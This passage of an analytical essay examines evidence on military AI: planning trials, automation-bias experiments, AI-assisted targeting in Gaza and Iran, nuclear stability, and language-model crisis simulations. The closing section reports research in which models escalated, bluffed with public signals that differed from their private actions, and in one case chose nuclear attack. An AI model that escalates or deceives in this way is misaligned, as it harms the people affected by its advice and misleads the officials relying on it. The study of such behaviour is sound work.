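Results from the trial a few months earlier were less impressive. The software was about as accurate as the human crews, and in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. Claude mentioned a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon although clouds would have blocked its sensor. In the third trial the organisers announced the effects of weather themselves because the simulation could not fully include it.

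A valid plan can also fail because the enemy reacts. None of the Air Force's accounts describes an opponent who fed false information to the crews or the software. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later experiment, quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but it gives no scores. The DASH results so far are good evidence that software can quickly turn a written briefing into competent plans, but very weak evidence of how well it plans against an opponent trying to mislead it.

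### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even an accurate tool helps only if officers respond sensibly to its advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz gives the example of a user who treats an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as though it were right 95% of the time. He expects the temptation to trust algorithms too much to grow as they improve, because people don't defer to one that is plainly no better than chance.

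Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to such advice. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds to look and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. In most rounds, participants then received advice that was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answer.

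People changed their initial answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 19% for people who were least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. People followed human advisers more often than AI advisers when the advisers had been thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in training.

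Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses almost no accuracy by following random advice, so the experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does. The participants were also members of the public, and they faced no decoys designed to fool them or their adviser. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because low-ranking personnel would do this kind of task. That seems right for people using a tool for the first time, but less so for a crew that has worked with it for a year and knows its faults.

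Other evidence suggests the opposite. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The War Zone describes a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

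Accepting a tool's wrong answers and overruling its correct ones can each matter as much as the tool's own accuracy. If a tool is right 90% of the time, and officers catch half of its errors and accept all its correct answers, the team is right 95% of the time. If they catch none of the errors and overrule one correct answer in ten, the team is right 81% of the time. A forecaster therefore can't predict how often a headquarters will be right from the tool's accuracy alone.

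### Targets in Gaza and Iran

In wartime, the number of targets a system produces is the easiest result to publish. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a new AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

Israel used such systems on a much larger scale in the war that began in October 2023. One, called the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found about 10% of the names to be wrong, and that reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on each name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database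 for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers' figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names would take one person about 200 hours, or five weeks of work. Whether Lavender was accurate enough depends on what it was for, which is disputed. An error rate of 10% could be acceptable in a list of leads for analysts to investigate, but it would be appalling in a list of people to kill.

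The United States used Maven more heavily in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said American forces had used it to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude, an Anthropic language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By comparison, the 1991 war against Iraq opened with strikes on 150 targets, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties.

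AI doesn't account for the whole increase. Guided weapons were far more common in 2026 than in 1991, and planners can prepare the first day of an air campaign long in advance. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven had produced in Iran, but it released figures on use, which peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, 45 times the earlier peak. (A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes.) These figures are strong evidence of rapid adoption, but they don't measure the quality of the recommendations, because bad ones would use as many tokens as good ones.

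On the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the strike killed over 170 people, most of them students, and cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Sources told CNN that the US military had taken the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a target database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late.

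Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether a person checked it, so the strike is not a proven AI error. People have also bombed the wrong building without using AI. But as the number of strikes rises, the error rate has to fall to keep the number of mistakes constant. If 2% of 150 strikes a day hit the wrong place, that is three mistakes. At 1,000 strikes a day, the error rate would have to fall to 0.3% to keep the number at three, even though each target would probably get less attention.

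### Speed and victory

The wars in Gaza and Iran provide little evidence that faster targeting brings victory. Israel could produce targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before, yet the war lasted two years, and Hamas was still operating there when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025. The Associated Press reported that Israel had also used AI to sift intelligence for its attack on Iran in June 2025. That campaign lasted 12 days, and eight months later Israel and the United States were bombing Iran again. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described the war as ongoing more than three months after it began.

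These wars might have gone worse without AI, and no comparison could settle whether they would have. The cases are few, and in all of them one side had overwhelming control of the air. They can't show what would happen between two forces with equally good software, where being a minute faster might decide who fires first.

Horowitz distinguishes tactical speed, as when an autonomous aircraft carries out a mission that a person has assigned, from the speed of a whole campaign. A fast tactical decision can determine whether an interceptor stops a missile, but it has much less influence on whether a government under attack gives in. In the 1990s, the planners of the revolution in military affairs overlooked this difference when they assumed that deciding faster would win wars.

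### Cheap prediction, expensive judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a general explanation of where AI should help commanders and where it should not. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. By *prediction* they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. *Judgement* means deciding what is worth achieving and what losses to accept for it. They argue that when prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, because an organisation that makes more predictions needs more of both, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

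Suppose the software gives a 92% probability that a building is an enemy headquarters. Let V be the value of destroying a headquarters and C the harm of destroying something else. A strike is worthwhile if pV > (1 − p)C, so p must exceed C / (V + C). A commander who considers the harm nine times as great as the benefit needs a probability above 90% and would attack, while one who considers it 19 times as great needs more than 95% and would hold back. They could not find the right ratio by collecting more data about the building. If they apply a ratio automatically to 1,000 buildings, a poor judgement affects every decision.

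Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by these two requirements.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

They also predict that when a machine solves a problem well, an intelligent opponent will change the problem. Israel's Iron Dome automatically launches interceptors at rockets heading for populated areas. It has a clear goal and good data, because radar can track a rocket's path, and it reportedly stops about 90% of those rockets. Israel's opponents can still fire more rockets than the system can handle, or use rockets that cost a fraction of what the interceptors do.

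In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI works well because it operates inside stable institutions. Companies collect data in standard forms, repeat the same transactions millions of times and obey the same laws. War is rare and chaotic, and it involves adversaries who want the data to be wrong. He therefore expects armed forces to use AI mostly where they can create orderly conditions for it, and to become more bureaucratic in the process.

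The evidence since then mostly supports both arguments about data. The winning company in Las Vegas created the kind of order Lindsay describes when it cleaned up the briefing. If the reports about the school are right, the weak point was an old database entry, not the speed of the software. Lindsay was less accurate about the pace of adoption. He joked in 2023 that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be. Less than three years later, American staffs were using Maven to help strike hundreds of targets a day. People still approved the strikes, so this was not fully war at machine speed, but it was much closer than his joke implied.

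### Do general-purpose models escape these limits?

Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about systems that learned one task from many examples. They attributed recent successes to better statistical prediction, not to progress towards general intelligence. Current language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous range of text and can attempt tasks that nobody trained them for. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable models to stay ahead of competitors.

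The best argument for this view is that a general model doesn't need records of a thousand similar battles. In the third DASH trial, the software worked on an unfamiliar problem with about 20 pages of briefing, and the best tool did far better than the people. The shortage of data on war therefore seems to matter less for planning than it appeared to in 2020. The tool's programmers had to prepare the briefing, but the newest models could probably do much of that. They might also help with bad data, for example by comparing an old database entry with a recent satellite photograph and warning that a building now has a playground.

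Judgement may also be partly automatable. A model given a commander's orders and past decisions might predict that commander's choices quite accurately. Horowitz adds that sceptics should ask who did the job before and how well. A staff whose own plans are valid 48% of the time can benefit a lot from an imperfect assistant.

A more intelligent AI can't supply a fact that no sensor has recorded, and an enemy can still try to deceive it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* lists deception among the main causes of biased military data. It also warns that language models can state errors confidently and invent justifications for them. A busy officer may find it harder to question a wrong target when it comes with a well-written legal case. Horowitz thinks AI could be in every military system within a decade, but he says that a general chatbot would not detect a missile launch any faster,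 because that task needs specialised data.

General models have thus weakened the claim that AI can't plan in unfamiliar situations, but they have weakened the claims about missing facts and deception much less. A trial could test those claims directly by having one team try to mislead the software, then scoring the plans by what happened when that team fought back.

### What the Pentagon can predict about its own software

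The Pentagon should be in the best position to forecast how its algorithms will perform, but Carol Kuntz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) finds in *Artificial Intelligence And War* (2025) that it lacks the tools to do so. She reports that some individual programmes have excellent measures, but sees no sign of department-wide measures that a commander could use to predict an algorithm's accuracy in a particular battle. She thinks the United States needs networks of sensors and weapons, at times firing autonomously, to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but that it can't responsibly rely on them until it can predict their errors.

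Part of the difficulty is statistical. To be 95% confident that an algorithm's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Those trials must also resemble wartime conditions. If the enemy changes its camouflage, the tester may have to start again, and a tester in peacetime doesn't know what the new camouflage will look like.

Kuntz relied on public information, so the Pentagon may have better tools than she knew of. Stanley said in May 2026 that his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that the department still struggles to tell whether AI works in real conditions. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks says the department can't independently verify what its suppliers deliver.

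Kuntz proposed that a few senior commands spend two to four years developing ways to use AI and testing them in wargames, while they and the Pentagon's AI office competed to build the missing tools. Even if the Pentagon had adopted her plan immediately, the work would have lasted until at least mid-2027, more than a year after Maven helped select targets in Iran.

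## Strategic stability: theory, near misses and simulated crises

The campaigns in Gaza and Iran provide data, though imperfect, on how targeting software performs in war. There is no comparable record for nuclear war, so forecasters have to rely on models, false alarms, war games and earlier nuclear forecasts.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) summarises three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability by 2040, but not on how. The question is difficult partly because the aims of nuclear strategy conflict. A state deters a surprise attack best if its retaliation is certain and overwhelming. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and watching each other nervously, the same readiness to retaliate could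 turn a mistake into a war.

Researchers mostly discuss four ways AI might raise or lower the risk. Each depends partly on technical questions that tests can help answer and partly on what leaders believe.

| Route | What tests can inform | What depends on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | How often sensors and software locate a hidden launcher, and for how long | Whether the owner thinks its weapons are still safe, and whether an attacker would gamble on having found them all |
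| Faster or better warning | How often the system misses an attack or reports a false one | How likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm |
| Delegated launch | Whether the machinery works when communications fail | Whether the opponent knows about it and takes it seriously |
| Conventional war at machine speed | How quickly an attacker could destroy radars and command posts | Whether the victim sees those attacks as the start of a nuclear strike |

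### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missiles became accurate enough to destroy fixed silos, so nuclear powers also put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Software that combined data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors might find these submarines and launchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that if an opponent could reliably locate a state's missile submarines, that state could become less confident that it can retaliate.

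A mobile launcher that has been located can still escape by driving away while the weapon is in flight. At 30 km/h it could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, an area of about 79 km². Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads, on missiles with a ten-minute flight, to cover one launcher. An attacker firing cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two per launcher. The area to cover shrinks with the square of the flight time, so an attacker may gain more from moving its weapons closer than from improving its software. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

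Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that underwater drones will soon make the oceans transparent enough to expose submarines, because the drones are small, have little power and can't communicate easily under water. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) present a scenario, rather than a forecast, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the idea that AI will speed up science.

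One of their examples is a better magnetic sensor, which would detect the disturbance a submarine's metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times as far away. If the range increases from one kilometre to ten, each sensor covers about 314 km², and covering the North Atlantic takes about 130,000 sensors instead of 13 million. A rich country could conceivably build that many, but they would still need power, a way to report, and freedom from interference by the other side's navy.

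### The chance that some weapons survive

Suppose a state has n hidden launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p. If the detections are independent, the attacker destroys all of them with probability pⁿ, and at least one survives with probability 1 − pⁿ.

Detections may also be correlated. Suppose the attacker tries to break the code that every launcher uses to report its position. There is an 80% chance that this works and the attacker finds every launcher. If it fails, the attacker finds each one independently with a probability of 50%. The average probability of finding a given launcher is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, but the chance that at least one of n launchers survives is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

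| Launchers | Independent, p = 50% | Independent, p = 90% | Independent, p = 99% | Correlated, 90% on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 39% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 20% |

Building more launchers is a good answer to better sensors when detections are independent, but it hardly helps when they are correlated. With 50 launchers, an average of five survive in both of the 90% cases, but in the correlated case there is an 80% chance that none survive and a 20% chance that about 25 do. Adding a different kind of weapon helps much more. One submarine that doesn't use the broken code, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of finding, raises the chance that something survives from 20% to about 60%.

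The independent case also shows how brief an attacker's opportunity might be. If 50 launchers pass in and out of view independently, and the attacker can see each one 90% of the time, it can see all of them at once only 0.5% of the time, or about seven minutes a day. Geist and Lohn also expect such opportunities to last only minutes, and worry that this would pressure an attacker to strike while it can.

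A navy can estimate p by hunting its own submarines in exercises, but not the correlation, because that may come from a weakness it hasn't discovered. Exercises also can't show whether a leader would accept a one-in-five chance of 25 launchers firing back. Most leaders would presumably refuse, but the state that owns the launchers can't be sure. Geist and Lohn therefore think a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that already works.

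### Warning and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov later said that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

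Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. War was possible, but nobody can give a probability. Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, and his superiors could also have waited a few minutes for radar data.

A simple calculation shows that his reasoning was sound. Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real attacks. The table gives the probability that an alarm is real, depending on how often the system raises false alarms and how likely an attack was that day.

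| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm a year | One false alarm a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 26% | 97% |

Engineers can work on the difference between the columns, but the equally large difference between the rows depends on political judgement. September 1983 was closer to the lower row than most months because the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. With the better system, officers in a crisis would be nearly certain that an alarm was real, which is what a government wants unless the alarm is one of the rare false ones.

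Proving that a system is that good would also be very hard. By the same arithmetic that applies to targeting algorithms, testers would need about 300 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a century. They could run the software on old satellite data, but this includes only the cloud and sunlight conditions that satellites have already recorded.

Horowitz adds that an algorithm would have to learn what an attack looks like from simulated data. Governments might then employ fewer watch officers, and those who remained might defer to the machine because of automation bias. But software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more of the half-hour or so before an intercontinental missile arrived. Geist and Lohn also think warning could become more reliable, but point out that an attacker might discover a pattern of launches that the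 software classifies as harmless.

### Delegated launch and war at machine speed

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about whether the system was ever fully in service. Geist and Lohn write that Soviet leaders apparently rejected a version that would have launched the missiles without any human decision, and that Russian media say Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI.

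Delegated launch could calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation don't have to fire at the first alarm. It could also make threats more believable. A War on the Rocks essay gives the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening nuclear use if NATO intervened. Leaders might be less likely to doubt such a threat if a machine, rather than a person, would carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises survey experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. But these experiments measure how people react to hypothetical threats. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly have deterred Washington at the time.

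The United States, Britain, France and China have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This makes fully automatic launch by those four unlikely for now, though outsiders can't inspect the software that advises the humans.

AI could also raise the nuclear risk by making conventional defeat faster. A state that expects to lose its command posts within hours might hand launch authority to junior officers, or plan to launch as soon as it sees an attack coming. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat need not change much. He concedes that the argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications, because an attack on either force then affects both. The fast American air campaign against Iran is poor evidence of how a nuclear power would react, because Iran had no nuclear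 weapons.

### Three older nuclear forecasts

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that ten would have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. By 1975 at most seven countries had them, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested a device it called peaceful. Kennedy's lower figure for 1975 was eight too high, and a forecast of no change would have been three too low. Three countries had followed the United States in the 15 years to 1960, and extending that rate of one every five years from 1963 would have come closest, giving about six by 1975. The same rate gives 15 by 2018, when Geist and Lohn counted nine, so proliferation later slowed.

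Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and governments did act. They opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed several allies to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. He may still have judged the danger correctly, but his error shows that states able to build a weapon often choose not to. This matters for anyone who forecasts the spread of military AI from technical ability alone.

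Predictions that the oceans would become transparent go back at least to the 1960s. In the following decades, supporters of new land-based American missiles argued for them partly on the grounds that submarines might one day become easy to find. Few of these warnings had a date, so they are hard to score, but more than half a century later nuclear powers still regard submarines as the safest place for missiles. A narrower prediction that some submarines would become trackable would have been right, because American microphones on the seabed could follow many of the noisy Soviet submarines of the 1960s and 1970s. The Soviet navy learned about this partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow. The navy built much quieter submarines and kept many of them close to home, where its fleet could protect them.

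The ocean was fairly transparent to the Americans for a time, until the other side's response reversed this. The Americans kept their success secret, as any navy would, so outsiders scoring the forecast in 1975 would have marked it wrong without knowing about that success.

The third forecast was about multiple-warhead missiles, which can each strike several widely separated targets. The United States began deploying them in 1970. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, American policymakers assumed it would take a generation for anyone to match their skill at making small warheads, and in 1971 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, called the technology the last frontier of American advantage in strategic weapons. The Soviet Union deployed its own by about 1975, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads each.

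The article uses this as an example of the *fallacy of the last move*, the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent, decisive advantage. Using earlier Soviet lags as a simple baseline would have avoided the mistake. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and its first two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after, so it was reasonable to guess that it would match a new American weapon within about five years.

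The weapon also made both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, destroying the other side's missiles takes 200 missiles, more than the attacker has. With three warheads per missile it takes 67, and with ten it takes 20, so the side that fires first can destroy the other's missiles and still have some left. Anyone could have worked this out in 1970, but only by assuming that the Soviet Union would get the weapon too.

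### Does confidence make states cautious?

Horowitz theorizes that the less confident a state is that some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, the more reason it has to hand warning or launch decisions to AI that might fail. If so, the United States should be cautious, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it says could carry a huge warhead across an ocean, seems to fit the theory too. Horowitz thinks autocrats may also find automation attractive because they worry that soldiers might disobey an order to launch.

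He also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new tool too much at first, and after some accidents they may trust it too little. An army could therefore rely on a warning algorithm that isn't ready, or later reject one that would have caught a false alarm.

Horowitz writes that it is "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one", because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. His theory is plausible, but Russia shows how difficult it will be to test. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, with submarines, silos and mobile launchers, so an outsider might expect it to feel secure. If researchers treat the fact that it builds weapons like Poseidon as evidence that it lacks confidence, the theory can't be proved wrong. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, also uses the Russian case to question whether a single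 logic of deterrence applies to every state.

A fair test would rate each state's confidence before looking at its AI. Even then, the sample would be only the nine nuclear states. If a researcher predicted from these ratings which four would automate most, random guessing would get at least three of the four right about 17% of the time, so only a perfect prediction would be strong evidence.

Geist and Lohn ask how a rival's AI will affect a state's confidence, whereas Horowitz starts from that confidence and asks what the state will do with AI. Together, the arguments are worrying, because if American tracking software made Russian leaders doubt their mobile missiles, Horowitz's theory implies that they would take more risks with their own AI. Geist and Lohn interpret some Russian decisions in this way. Anxiety about mobile missiles seems to have helped persuade Moscow to invest again in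 large silo-based ones, which it might have to launch while an American attack was still under way. Nobody had yet shown that AI could find mobile launchers, so leaders' beliefs about the technology mattered more than its actual capabilities.

Horowitz objects mainly that such pessimism often assumes generals will behave carelessly. Armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them, especially nuclear ones. Some AI researchers at the RAND workshops objected instead that a state could regain its confidence by fooling an opponent's tracking software with decoys or altered signals. That would restore stability only if the state trusted its own deception, which it could never fully test against the opponent's real software.

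### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a much larger change. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that a state with sole control of it might invent weapons that end nuclear deterrence. The possibilities they list include technology that makes submarines detectable throughout the ocean, software that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

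They expect rivals to prevent this by sabotage. A state that saw a rival racing ahead could spy on the rival's AI project, corrupt its training data, hack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state would know this, none could expect to win the race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

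An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. The saboteur must therefore guess how close the rival is to building it. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and agreed rules to reduce the guesswork, but a state about to win would have good reason to refuse them.

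Pruet and colleagues show that a state that is behind in AI loses more by attacking its rival than by waiting if the military benefits of AI grow gradually, but may prefer to attack if they arrive abruptly. Suppose the state would suffer 30 units of harm from retaliation if it attacked the rival's data centres, 10 from falling behind gradually, and 80 from falling behind abruptly. The expected harm from waiting is then 10 + 70q, where q is the probability of an abrupt jump, so attacking looks better once q exceeds 29%. AI researchers' estimates of q differ by far more than 29 percentage points, so two governments with the same intelligence could reach opposite decisions.

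It would also be hard to tell whether MAIM was right. Covert sabotage looks like an ordinary technical failure, and if no attack occurs, the threat may have worked or nobody may have been planning one.

The claim about new weapons can at least be examined in parts. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. An essay in Lawfare stresses how simple nuclear weapons are by comparison, since the first bombs contained no computers and missile submarines are small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed about their article on the subject, agree that the dispute depends on whether AI will let a state find and destroy all of an opponent's weapons.

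Recent AI progress in mathematics and programming makes faster weapons research more plausible than it was in 2018. But a disarming strike by 2035 would also require building and deploying the sensors within a few years, and large physical programmes have usually run late. The target country would also have to do nothing in response, as Laird assumed of the Soviet Union. It could instead add decoys, change its codes or send more submarines to sea. It could also launch on warning, which would defeat the strike but make an accidental war more likely.

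### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tried to get evidence about escalation by having language models play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn a nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

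They scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. The table shows averages for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Escalation score | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No model showed a statistically significant move towards peace. Escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and scenario, but most of these increases were not significant. In some simulations, the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

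The escalation score is a poor measure of danger, because many small hostile acts can add up to as much as a few catastrophic ones. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, even though GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons 17 times as often. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat but never used a nuclear weapon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, so even knowing which company made a model did not help predict how that company's next model would behave.

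Payne used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players moved simultaneously. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

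The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Soviet leaders, by contrast, withdrew their missiles from Cuba in 1962, during the most dangerous nuclear crisis so far.

Results differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Claude won all its games against rivals without a deadline and a third of them with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne's percentages imply that GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline and eight with one, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. If the effect is real, a staff officer could reverse a model's advice by mentioning a deadline.

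None of these simulations measures what governments would do. Each of Payne's games ended with a winner, and a model that plays to win has less reason to settle. The models also had no voters to answer to, no allies to consult and no families in the target cities. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. The limit on the Newport war games applies here too, except that a language model's idea of plausible behaviour comes from its training text. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models escalated because scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they de-escalate.

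Comparing models with people is more useful. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in the same fictional US-China crisis. This is evidence about the models as advisers, their most likely role, but it doesn't show whether a president would take their advice.

Researchers could test that with teams of human players by giving a random half of the teams an AI adviser. If 30% of teams without the adviser used nuclear weapons, the researchers would need about 160 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%. No government has that many people with experience of nuclear decisions, so most of the players would have to be students or junior officers.
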